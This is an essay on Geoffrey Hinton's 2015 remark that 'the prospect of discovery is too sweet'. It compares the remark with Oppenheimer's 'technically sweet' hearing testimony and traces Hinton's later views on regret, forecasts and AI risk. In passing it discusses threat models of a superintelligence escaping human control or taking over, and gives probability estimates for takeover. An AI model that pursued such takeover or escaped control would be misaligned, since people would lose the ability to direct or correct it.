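# Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 remark that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet"

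## What Hinton said in 2015, and how it was reported

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern artificial intelligence (AI), said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" on 22 May 2015 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, in London. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just asked him why he did AI research if he expected governments to turn the results against people. Raffi Khatchadourian, a reporter for *The New Yorker*, heard the answer and quoted it in "The Doomsday Invention", his profile of Bostrom in the magazine's issue of 23 November 2015.

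The remark might have remained a minor detail in a long magazine article had Hinton not left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When the profile first appeared, readers differed over whether the exchange was worth noticing. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended the profile to followers of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, but did not mention Hinton. On the same day, Benzon (2015), in *Horikoshi among us today*, quoted the exchange with Hinton and almost nothing else.

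Hinton was 67 at the time and had spent decades working on neural networks. These are programs built from simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. The use of networks with many layers of units is called deep learning. For much of Hinton's career, most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 a network from his group won ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, with an error rate of 16%. By 2015 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu had brought the rate below 5%, which is about as low as the human rate. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013, and he then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto.

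Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine much cleverer than people would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Khatchadourian's profile is mostly about Bostrom and this argument, and Hinton has a small part in it.

In this section, human-level AI means a machine that can reason about as well as a person, which Khatchadourian often calls simply "A.I." Superintelligence means a machine that greatly outperforms the most capable people at nearly all mental work. Misuse is harm done by people or governments who use AI as a tool. Loss of control is harm done because people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. If a secret police force uses AI to read everyone's messages, that is misuse, even if the software works exactly as directed.

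### The meeting

The date comes from the Royal Society's page about the event, *Machine learning* (2015). The meeting ran from 8:30 am to 6 pm, with more than 150 delegates from industry, universities, government and the press. Hinton gave the keynote. Twelve other speakers covered software, hardware, applications and social effects, according to the *Machine learning conference report*, which the Royal Society issued that December.

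In a technical talk, Hinton explained how neural networks learn and how they had improved speech recognition and translation. He also showed a system that writes captions for photographs. Its caption for a picture of a small child with a soft toy described the child as "holding a stuffed animal". Hinton pointed out that nobody could tell whether the network had detected the holding in the image or had chosen the word because it usually links a child and a toy. He also said that machines were still "a few orders of magnitude" short of the computing resources needed to understand documents as people do.

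Bostrom spoke for about 15 minutes in the session on social and economic impacts. He described machine intelligence as "the last invention we'd ever need to make" and called for a new field of research on the "control problem", or how to keep a superintelligence serving human purposes.

Hinton was rather alone in his pessimism. The technology writer Wendy Grossman was struck by the day's generally optimistic tone. In her column *The end*, Grossman (2015) named Bostrom as the only speaker who seemed worried that advanced machines might prefer to run things to suit themselves. She described Hinton's caption system at some length but attributed no such worry to him. He seems to have voiced his pessimism only in the conversation afterwards.

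On stage, Hinton told the meeting that government money for "translational" research, meaning research aimed at turning science into products, had if anything slowed deep learning down, and that "what was important was curiosity driven research". He was explaining how the field had succeeded, not defending himself. Still, he had already praised curiosity in front of the whole audience on the day he named it to Bostrom as his own motive.

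### The exchange

As the conference was winding down, Khatchadourian found the two men among a group of researchers. Hinton was saying that he did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said. He must have meant human-level AI, because Google had been using his methods for voice search on Android phones since 2012.

Hinton's forecast of "no sooner than 2070" was late by the standards of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues had surveyed leading AI experts, and half of them thought that human-level AI could arrive by 2050. The forecast also seems at odds with what Hinton had said the day before in the Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). There he predicted that computers would have "common sense" within a decade and that people might come to treat them as friends not long afterwards. The two predictions are compatible if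 common sense, as Hinton used the phrase, falls well short of everything a human mind can do, but he did not explain to either reporter why the rest would take at least another forty-five years. He probably meant 2070 as a way of saying that human-level AI was a long way off.

He then added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Earlier that day, in reply to an attendee, Bostrom had divided people into those who think controlling a superintelligence is hopeless and those who think it is easy. Hinton appears to have been placing himself in the first group.

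Bostrom checked what Hinton meant by asking whether he thought AI would "not be a cause for good". Hinton had taken his label from a debate about loss of control, but the reason he gave for it was misuse: "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." Khatchadourian adds, without quoting him, that Hinton believed agencies like the National Security Agency (NSA) were already trying to abuse similar technology. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, the American electronic surveillance agency, had revealed the extent of its monitoring two years earlier.

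"Then why are you doing the research?" Bostrom asked. By "then", he meant given what Hinton had just said about governments. In Khatchadourian's account of the conversation, nobody had yet mentioned extinction or machines taking over.

"I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton said, but he did not say what they were. He may have been thinking of arguments made earlier that day. Malcolm Grant, the chair of NHS England, had talked about better diagnosis, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that his company would solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". Hinton may also have meant the familiar defence that if one scientist declines to do the work, somebody else will.

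Hinton did not call any of the usual arguments false, and he may well have thought some of them sound. But he said his real reason for doing the research was different: "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." This would be a poor justification, since the pleasure of discovery does nothing for the people whom a government terrorizes with the results. Hinton's phrasing suggests that he knew this, because he would hardly have set the usual defences aside first if he thought he was offering a good one.

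Khatchadourian writes in the profile that Hinton "smiled awkwardly". Khatchadourian also connects the word "sweet" with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later spoke of ideas that are "technically sweet". Hinton does not mention Oppenheimer in the quoted conversation.

### Two fears, two questioners

The subject of control came up only after the remark, when Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared the idea to a child controlling its parents, and said less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones.

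Hinton gave this bleak answer about parents and children to Khatchadourian when discussing control, and the "too sweet" answer to Bostrom when discussing misuse. He gave them within a short time of each other, and readers who know him for his later warnings will naturally combine them. He then seems to admit that he is building something nobody will be able to control, and that he carries on because it is fun. In the published account, nobody asked him why he did research that might end in loss of control.

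Hinton seems to have already held his opinion about control when he called discovery "too sweet", since it cannot have changed between one question and the next. His choice of the "hopeless" camp also suggests this. But he thought human-level AI was at least fifty-five years away, and a machine that nobody could control would presumably come no sooner. He believed the abuse by governments had already begun, so in May 2015 misuse was the harm he had to reconcile with his daily work.

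Hinton's interview with the Guardian, which is independent of Khatchadourian, supports this reading. The newspaper asked him about Elon Musk's warning that something seriously dangerous could happen within five or ten years. Hinton replied that he was "more scared about the things that have already happened", and named the NSA's surveillance. He then said that making the technology work better would "help the NSA misuse it more", which is nearly the same admission that Bostrom would draw from him a day later. That worried him more than "autonomous killer robots" did.

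He ranked the dangers slightly differently in an undated interview, BBVA's *Geoff Hinton*, where he called autonomous weapons "a real danger" and said it would be a long time before anyone needed to worry about more intelligent machines taking over. He ranked weapons higher there, but still put harm done by people using AI well ahead of harm done by AI that has escaped human control.

### How far to trust the quotation

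The only source for the remark is Khatchadourian, who was present, put the important sentences in quotation marks, and published them under his own name six months later. There is no known recording. The Royal Society filmed the meeting, but the conversation with Hinton took place off the stage. The listing for the session in which Bostrom spoke, reposted as *Socioeconomic impacts of machine learning* (2016), consists of three talks and a panel discussion. The Royal Society's written report does not help either, since it summarises the day's talks and does not claim to record them verbatim.

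The Guardian interview makes Khatchadourian's account easier to believe. Within two days, Hinton told two reporters that he feared what governments would do with better AI, and he mentioned the NSA to both. It would be strange if Khatchadourian had reported that part correctly and invented the rest. But the interview confirms only the fear. Khatchadourian is the only source from that week for Hinton's motive and for the word "sweet".

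The tone of Hinton's remark is harder to establish than its wording. Hinton likes to joke. He told the Guardian that computers would find irony difficult and would "reach the level of Americans before Brits". His awkward smile after "too sweet" could fit a confession or a quip that came out more serious than he intended, and a few lines of dialogue from the end of a long day are not enough to tell which. They are also weak evidence about his character, because he was answering a pointed question from a near-opponent, on his feet, with colleagues listening.

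In the passage as Benzon copied it in November 2015, Hinton's sentence ends at "sweet". The paraphrase "too sweet to stop" adds two words he did not say. English speakers expect something to follow "too sweet", as in "too sweet to resist", so it is easy to supply an ending without noticing. Bostrom had asked Hinton why he was doing the research, and Hinton said what attracted him to it. Adding "to stop" turns that statement about his motive into a claim about what is possible. It suggests either that Hinton could not have given up the research or that nobody could have halted the field, and he made neither claim.

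## What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" on 13 April 1954, the second day of a closed hearing on whether the American government could still trust him with its secrets. He had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, then chaired the General Advisory Committee from 1947 to 1952. Its nine members, mostly scientists, advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after the four-week hearing.

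*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, traces the case to William Borden, a former congressional aide. Borden had accused Oppenheimer of spying for the Soviet Union, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon. Oppenheimer therefore had to explain why he had opposed it and convince the board that he had not kept obstructing it after President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950.

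Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" while discussing the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised his government not to build. He mentioned the atomic bomb only as a precedent. Khatchadourian introduces the quotation as something Oppenheimer "said of the bomb", which will probably make most readers think of Hiroshima.

### The advice of October 1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists at the time called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its size has no natural limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American scientists and politicians then pressed for a crash programme to build the Super, and the AEC asked the committee for its advice. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

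In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, given a determined effort. All eight members nonetheless opposed making that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex arguing that "a super bomb should never be produced" because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped the United States could set an example of restraint, and argued that its atomic bombs would be enough to respond with if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway.

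The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop such bombs.

### What changed by 1951

In 1949 the committee was considering essentially one design, and during 1950 that design's prospects got worse. As Galison and Bernstein recount, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. The design also required tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and estimates of how much it needed kept rising. The chairman of the AEC told Congress that the country might have to give up a hundred or more atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb.

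In March 1951 Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent advocate, proposed a different way of using an atomic bomb to set off the fusion. Within a month Teller had a new type of weapon on paper. It avoided many of the old difficulties and seemed likely to be practical and fairly cheap. Oppenheimer later called this idea sweet, meaning that the solution was so elegant that scientists would want to carry it out.

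### The passage in order

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the testimony. Questioned by his own lawyer, Oppenheimer began by taking the board through the 1949 report. He insisted that the members had opposed the bomb because they disliked it, and not because they thought it impossible to build. He said it was a matter of speculation whether the committee would have taken the same view with the technical knowledge it gained later.

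He returned to that question a few minutes later, though he said it was not very meaningful for him to speculate. In his judgement, when scientists see something "technically sweet", their reaction is "you go ahead and do it", and any argument over its use comes "only after you have had your technical success". He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. He found it hard to imagine that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by early 1951. He added that the board could ask the others, and that some of them would disagree.

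In Oppenheimer's testimony, "you go ahead and do it" is closer to a prediction than to the advice it can sound like when quoted alone. He was guessing how he and his colleagues would have behaved if the good design had arrived two years earlier, and he supported the guess with a general observation about scientists.

The guess needed some support because it is hard to reconcile with what he had just said. If the committee objected to the weapon on moral grounds, a better design should not have mattered. The 1951 bomb would kill as many civilians as the 1949 one, and the government was much more likely to get it. The "sweet" sentence explains the guess by claiming, rather unflatteringly, that a good enough design weakens scientists' objections, even those that aren't technical.

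Oppenheimer gave the board a second explanation. In judging a weapon, he said, one has to consider what the enemy is likely to do and "the extent to which this is an inevitable step anyway". He had come to think that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviet Union from pursuing the hydrogen bomb. A design that makes the bomb easy for one side presumably makes it easy for the other, so the 1951 discovery made restraint more dangerous as well as making the work more attractive. The physicist Hans Bethe had refused to work on the bomb in 1949. He joined after the breakthrough, and Galison and Bernstein say he did so because he now saw a race that the United States had to win, a reason unrelated to the design's elegance.

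Oppenheimer also testified that the committee never again raised the moral and political issues in its later advice on the hydrogen bomb. If that is right, its members had dropped those issues while the old design was still in trouble, so Truman's decision explains their silence better than the technical sweetness of the new design does.

### Whether it describes his own reasons

Galison and Bernstein accept much of what Oppenheimer said. They regard the 1951 idea as the turning point for most of the scientists, and they think some physicists found the new bomb attractive for purely technical reasons. They are more guarded about Oppenheimer himself, writing that he acknowledged that the work had to be done, "perhaps judging the idea 'sweet'". They also complain that other historians have relied too heavily on the hearing transcript, which makes the dispute look like a fight between two fixed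 camps. In their account, nearly all the leading figures changed sides, some of them several times.

They do not argue that the sentence misdescribes Oppenheimer's motives, but some of what they report suggests it does. In August 1945 he wrote to the Secretary of War, on behalf of a panel of four physicists, that the technical prospects for a hydrogen bomb were "quite favorable". By the end of September the panel was advising against building one. Arthur Compton, one of the four, explained that they would rather lose a war than win it through so great a human disaster. A favourable prospect is admittedly not yet a sweet design, but these physicists expected technical success and argued about whether to build the bomb before they had achieved it.

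The state of the technology also does not easily explain why Oppenheimer changed his mind in 1949. On 21 October he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the committee, that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the annex against it, though the design had not become noticeably less attractive technically. He later attributed the change to Conant, who had taken a firm moral stand at the meeting.

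The best evidence against the sentence as a description of Oppenheimer comes from 1952. The sweet design existed by then, and the first full-scale test was due that autumn. Oppenheimer sat on a State Department panel that tried to head off the test, in the hope that the United States and the Soviet Union might still agree to ban the weapon. By his own rule he should have waited for the technical success and argued afterwards. Teller did report that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new approach when he heard it in June 1951, so he was not simply hostile to the project. But Teller and several other advocates of the bomb did not believe that he had been won over, and they told the FBI or the President that he was holding the work back.

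He also had an obvious reason to tell the board that the new design had changed everything, because it suggested that his opposition had ended in 1951. His testimony about 1949 was unreliable too. In the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Roger Robb, the board's lawyer, got him to concede that the annex had opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, not just a crash effort. Oppenheimer had also testified that the absent ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, had not given his views before the meeting, but Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg had done so.

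On the other hand, Oppenheimer probably believed what he said. He volunteered the sentence to his own lawyer, even though it made his moral objection of 1949 look like something clever physics could overcome. If he had been inventing a defence, he would probably have invented a better one. The sentence seems to describe the mood among weapons physicists in 1951 fairly well, though it is a poor description of his own record.

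His precedent does not help much either. Galison and Bernstein agree that virtually no scientist challenged developing the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, but they say the project began out of fear that the Nazis would get one first. Oppenheimer was certainly drawn to the problem. In his written statement to the hearing, which Polenberg also reprints, he recalled that his early calculations in 1941 had left him "increasingly excited at the prospects". But during the war, excitement and fear were both reasons to build the bomb, so the episode cannot show that excitement alone would have been enough.

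### Hinton and Oppenheimer compared

The parallel with Hinton holds on one important point: each man had described the harm he foresaw, then said that the attraction of the work leads scientists to go ahead anyway. Neither claimed that the attraction made the work right. Galison and Bernstein group the arguments that the hydrogen bomb "had to be built" into three kinds: scientists must pursue whatever they can discover, they owed their country the best weapons, and the Soviet Union would build the bomb if America did not. All three are claims about duty or necessity, while "technically sweet" describes a temptation. Hinton made much the same distinction when he set aside "the usual arguments" before giving Bostrom his real reason.

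Oppenheimer used "sweet" for an idea that already existed and that a physicist could see would work, whereas Hinton used it for "the prospect of discovery", which concerns things nobody has found yet. The difference matters for anyone who hopes that scientists will hold back. By Oppenheimer's account, the committee found it easier to refuse in 1949 because it had only a clumsy design in front of it. The prospect of discovery, however, is there from the first day of a research programme and remains after a success.

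Oppenheimer was also speaking in hindsight. By April 1954 the United States had already tested hydrogen bombs, and he had been off the committee for almost two years. He was talking about a hypothetical report, whereas Hinton was explaining research he was doing at the time and could have given up.

Oppenheimer was mainly an adviser on the hydrogen bomb. He worked full-time at an academic institute in Princeton, and his committee's job included telling the government which weapons to pursue. In 1949 he advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Hinton was doing the research himself, for Google and the University of Toronto. He did not work for the governments whose conduct he feared, whereas Oppenheimer was advising the government that would own the weapon.

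The harms also differ, because a hydrogen bomb kills people when it works as its makers intend, whereas Hinton's answer to Bostrom expressed a fear that neural networks would be misused. The General Advisory Committee knew of no non-military use for research on the bomb, but neural networks already had plenty of harmless uses in 2015. Hinton therefore had a much easier defence than anyone who worked on the hydrogen bomb, which makes it more striking that he did not use it.

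Hinton's answer included nothing like the second half of Oppenheimer's sentence, in which people build the technology first and argue about it later. He had just placed himself in the "hopeless" camp, and he may not have expected a later debate to achieve much. The fiercest argument over the hydrogen bomb actually came before the technical success, and those who wanted restraint lost it.

Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, came closer to what Hinton said, because he too was in the middle of the work and looking forward to a result that nobody yet had. In October 1945 he told his colleagues why the laboratory should find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Galison and Bernstein report that he thought further testing would give people there some intellectual stimulus, and that another explosion like the first one "might even be FUN". He did not expect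 anyone to build the weapon soon, but "someday, someone must know the answer".

Magazine readers needed no explanation of who Oppenheimer was, while Bradbury's name would have meant little to most of them. Khatchadourian, not Hinton, made the comparison in 2015, although a 2023 press report says that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when asked about his work.

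## What Hinton has said about his motives since

Hinton's habit of paraphrasing Oppenheimer became public on 1 May 2023, when the New York Times reported that he had left Google. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Metz (2023) wrote that when people asked Hinton how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he used to reply with the "technically sweet" line, but that he "does not say that anymore."

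Metz's account makes the 2015 quotation more credible, because Hinton himself told a second reporter that he used to answer the question in much the same way. It also suggests that "too sweet" was something of a stock reply. Metz does not explain why Hinton stopped using it. Hinton may have come to think it was false, or only that it sounded bad.

Hinton gave Metz a different answer in 2023, one that did not mention the attraction of discovery. He said that part of him now regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This is probably one of the "usual arguments" he had declined to give Bostrom in 2015, when he admitted to the attraction instead. He called the argument an excuse, so he presumably did not think it settled the matter.

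### Why he left Google

Metz reported that Hinton quit Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and many later accounts repeat this. Hinton has since corrected it. In an interview transcript published in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway", and that he had only timed his departure so that he could talk openly to the New York Times. Brown had already reported in May 2023, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that Hinton's age was part of the reason.

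His departure is therefore weaker evidence of a change of heart than it looks. He retired on schedule, so leaving does not show how much he would sacrifice for his conscience. He had not fallen out with Google either, and told Zhao that it had behaved "fairly responsibly" while he was there. He did stay quiet until he left, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked for one of them.

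### What changed his mind

Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In his last years at Google, he tried to design hardware that worked more like a brain, with the strength of each connection built into the chip. Such a machine would use very little energy, but nobody could copy what it had learned, so its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a second *New Yorker* profile, describes how Hinton came to think, with some regret, that ordinary digital machines might be the more powerful kind.

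Hinton's reasoning starts from the fact that a digital network stores its knowledge as numbers, the strengths of its connections, so engineers can run the same network on thousands of computers at once. Each copy can learn from different material, and the copies can then pool the changes to their numbers so that every copy gains what the others learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections, so someone who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly, in words. Brown reports that Hinton also pointed out that the new language models had far fewer connections than a human brain yet seemed to hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

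He was also impressed by what the models could do. He told Rothman that when he asked ChatGPT to explain a joke he had made up, "Fox News is an oxy moron", its answer covered both the insult and the reference to the drug OxyContin. By May 2023 he had told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

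All of this concerns what machines can do and how soon they will do it. Hinton did not say he had reconsidered whether curiosity justifies dangerous research.

### The forecasts

In 2015 Hinton had put human-level AI no earlier than 2070. In December 2024 he thought there was an even chance of getting AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, or between 2029 and 2044. He gave this estimate in Stockholm, shortly before receiving the Nobel Prize in Physics, in an interview the Nobel organisation published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He then joked that since the guess was a year old, he should probably make it four to 19.

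The late end of Hinton's 2024 range is 26 years earlier than his 2015 minimum. The change is larger than that suggests, because the 2024 range was for a machine smarter than people, which is a more demanding target than the 2015 one of equaling them. However, the 2015 figure was a lower limit, while he gave only a 50% chance of reaching the target within the 2024 range and warned that it "may be much longer".

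Hinton's memory of his earlier views fits the record fairly well. He told Zhao that ten years before, he would have said a machine that could answer any question at the level of "a not very good expert" was about 30 years away. That would have meant roughly 2045, which is consistent with his expecting full human ability a few decades later. But he seems to remember himself as slightly more cautious than he was, since he told the Guardian in 2015 that computers would have common sense within a decade. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were "way off", a remark quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

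Because he was so wrong, he now distrusts long forecasts in general. He compares predicting AI to driving in fog, where you can see the car in front clearly at 100 yards but not at all at 200. He thinks we can see a year or two ahead fairly clearly, but that ten years is "much too far".

### Would somebody else have done it?

The "normal excuse" is the replaceability argument, which holds that one's work made little difference because someone else would have done it. In December 2025 Hinton told Zhao that if he had not been around, "things might have been delayed a week or two". He contrasted himself with Newton and Einstein, whose absence he said would have delayed science far longer, and complained that the media like to give one person credit for the work of many.

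There is good reason to think that somebody else would have done the work if Hinton hadn't. Neural networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Several researchers had explored the method since the 1960s, and Hinton developed it with two colleagues. The breakthrough of 2012 also depended on things he did not supply, including much faster computers and the more than 14 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled. Hinton calculated for Rothman that if he had started a program on a good research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the fastest systems of 2023 could have caught up in less than a second. Once machines like that existed, somebody would surely have tried large neural networks on them.

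But "a week or two" is hard to believe, and Hinton gave a reason to doubt it in the same interview. He said that 20 or 40 years ago there were "maybe a hundred people in the whole world" working on ideas like his, so anyone in the field had a reasonable chance of finding a good idea. Now that there are hundreds of thousands, he said, the chance is small. If that is right, each of those hundred people was much harder to replace than a researcher is today.

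Hinton was not a typical member of the hundred, either. He told Rothman that you could not work on neural networks at MIT, Berkeley or Stanford, and for years many of the best students came to him. As a graduate student, Yann LeCun, who later ran AI research at Meta, read a 1983 paper by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski and decided they were the only people in the world who understood the need for learning algorithms. Most computer scientists thought the approach was nonsense, and Hinton recalled in the Nobel interview that they more or less refused to let anyone publish work on it in their journals. The people who keep an unpopular field going are probably the hardest to replace, because most people who could replace them are working on something else.

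A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than a two-week delay, though nobody can measure it. By Hinton's account, a few years would be worth having, because he worries that superintelligence will arrive before people have worked out how to live with it.

The argument has another weakness, however long the delay would have been. All hundred researchers could have made it equally well, yet together they produced the technology. It also doesn't answer Bostrom's question, which was why Hinton did the research, not how much difference it made.

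### Two kinds of regret

Hinton's statements about regret appear inconsistent. In May 2023 he told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. In November Rothman reported that Hinton did not regret it and had recently sent a journalist who asked a link to Edith Piaf singing "Non, Je Ne Regrette Rien".

At a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he thought it might prove unfortunate that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier. A year later he made the same distinction to Zhao and said of the speed of progress,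 "I regret a bit that."

So he regrets how things are turning out but does not blame himself. He probably meant the same in his remark to Metz, but Metz paraphrased it, so we can't be sure. He has become gloomier since. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a BBC Newsnight interview, quotes him as "very sad" about what AI has become, though that doesn't mean he blames himself.

Hinton told Zhao that by "I would do the same again" he meant with the knowledge he had then. That makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Almost anyone who acted for reasons, including people who chose badly, would make the same choice again given the same information, so what matters is what he knew at the time.

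### How aware of the risks was he?

Hinton's later testimony fits worst with the 2015 exchange on how aware he was of AI's risks. "I wasn't very aware of the risks," he told Zhao of the time when he was helping to develop AI. He said he had thought it would be "mainly good", with wonderful uses in healthcare and education. Yet by 2015 he was already calling himself "hopeless". A slip in one transcript is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Sun (2025) reported the same later remarks on 8 December 2025 in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*.

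Hinton may have been thinking of the beginning of his career. He went on to say he had chosen the work "many years ago", and Zhao, summarizing the remark, takes him to mean when he began. What he says about superintelligence is believable for those years. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, remembers an "ebullient advocate" of an unfashionable approach, and doubts that even Hinton had grasped where it would lead. Hinton thought the project might take a century to succeed. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the world-destroying machine was a neural network, because the film at least made the technology look promising.

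By contrast, he seems to have worried about misuse from early on. He told Metz that he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which paid for most American AI research at the time. He gave Rothman another reason, that his wife loathed Ronald Reagan. He plainly had some idea then of what governments might do with AI, and he gave up a post over it but continued his research.

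The remark to Zhao makes more sense if he was thinking mainly of loss of control, because he went on to regret that people may not have time to learn to coexist with AI, which has little to do with surveillance. Even so, "not very aware" understates his awareness in 2015, when he told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. He has described his state of mind better elsewhere. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", which implies that he knew of it. In the Nobel interview he said he had thought superintelligence was a long way off and "we could worry about it later", which agrees with his 2015 forecast.

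But this does not reconcile "mainly good" with what Hinton said in 2015. The harm he described to Bostrom was misuse by governments, which he thought had already begun, so he could not have dismissed it as a problem for later. Either he was exaggerating his gloom for Bostrom, which is possible given his sense of humour, or by 2015 he no longer held the view he described to Zhao. The second explanation seems more likely, since he had said much the same to the Guardian the day before he spoke to Bostrom.

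Hinton's clear conscience is therefore much easier to justify for his decision to enter the field than for his decision to stay in it. When he chose neural networks in the 1970s, he had little reason to expect them to work soon, let alone to threaten anyone. In 2015 he was working for one of the richest companies in the world on methods he thought would help the NSA. Zhao did not ask whether he would make that choice again.

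This does not show that he ought to feel guilty regret as he defines it, which requires him to have known that the work was wrong. He could have expected governments to abuse AI and still thought his research acceptable, because of its benefits or because he was only one researcher among many, though he did not say so to Bostrom.

### Curiosity and other motives

Hinton stopped quoting Oppenheimer but continued to believe that curiosity drives research. In 2025 he told Fortune that researchers are motivated by curiosity about particular problems. This is close to his 2015 remark but less confessional, because in 2015 he was talking about himself and admitted that the attraction of discovery had outweighed a harm he could see. Someone absorbed in a particular problem may never think about the harm.

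Hinton was usually trying to understand the brain. He told Zhao that his mission had always been to understand how it learns, that he had "sort of failed at that", and that AI was a kind of side effect. His taste in algorithms supports this. He loved the Boltzmann machine, a network he invented with Sejnowski that learns by comparing real examples with ones it generates, and he hoped the brain worked the same way. "If I was God, I'd make it true," he told Rothman. He found backpropagation, which most modern AI relies on, "so unsatisfying intellectually", and used it because it worked better. So Hinton found the prospect of learning how minds work sweet, but he did not find the method that made AI powerful technically sweet in Oppenheimer's sense.

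"Too sweet" also leaves out a less attractive motive, the need to succeed. Hinton comes from a family of eminent scientists, and he said in Stockholm that he knew from an early age that he had to be "a successful academic or a failure". He told Rothman that he had always had to force himself to do science, unlike woodwork, and that "there was joy in it, but it was mostly anxiety". He was looking back in old age, and may sometimes have felt differently in 2015. Still, someone who feels that he has to succeed will find it hard to leave a field just as it begins to prove him right, whatever he thinks governments will do with it.

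### What he has reversed

In 2015 Hinton seems to have shared his pessimism only in private conversation and the occasional interview. By the end of 2025 he told Zhao that he was too old for research and that his mission was to warn people, especially that AI smarter than us may not need us.

His views on policy have changed more slowly. In May 2023 he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and argued that China would not stop if America did. Fortune (2023) also quoted a tweet in which he said developers should continue because of the possible benefits, but put comparable resources into safety. Six months later, when Rothman asked why we don't unplug AI, Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to think we would be better off without it, as we might have been without fossil fuels. He did not expect AI to be unplugged, because countries compete and it is too useful. *‘We’re creating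 alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He would have little reason to ask for one if he still thought the situation "hopeless".

Five days after that report, El País ran a headline in which Hinton said he was not a "doomer" and put the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. His earlier figure was 10% to 20%, but the two may not measure the same thing, so the drop may not show that he had become much more optimistic. In a CBS interview that Fortune reported in 2025, the 10% to 20% was the chance of AI taking over, and he called it a "wild guess". AI could take over without destroying anyone. In the best future he could describe to Zhao, people are alive but not in charge, and superintelligent machines look after them as a mother looks after a baby.

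The comparison is harder to make with what he told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* (2024) linked the 10% to 20% figure with human extinction within three decades, but also described the outcome more vaguely as "catastrophic consequences". If Hinton meant extinction, 1% is a real drop, unless he had a different period in mind. The headline figure has no time limit. He holds all these numbers loosely, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference.

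*Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) opens with the Oppenheimer line and the news that Hinton no longer says it. Alpañés also mentions that Hinton regrets his life's work to some extent. Metz reported all of this three years earlier, so the article is probably a retelling rather than a new admission.

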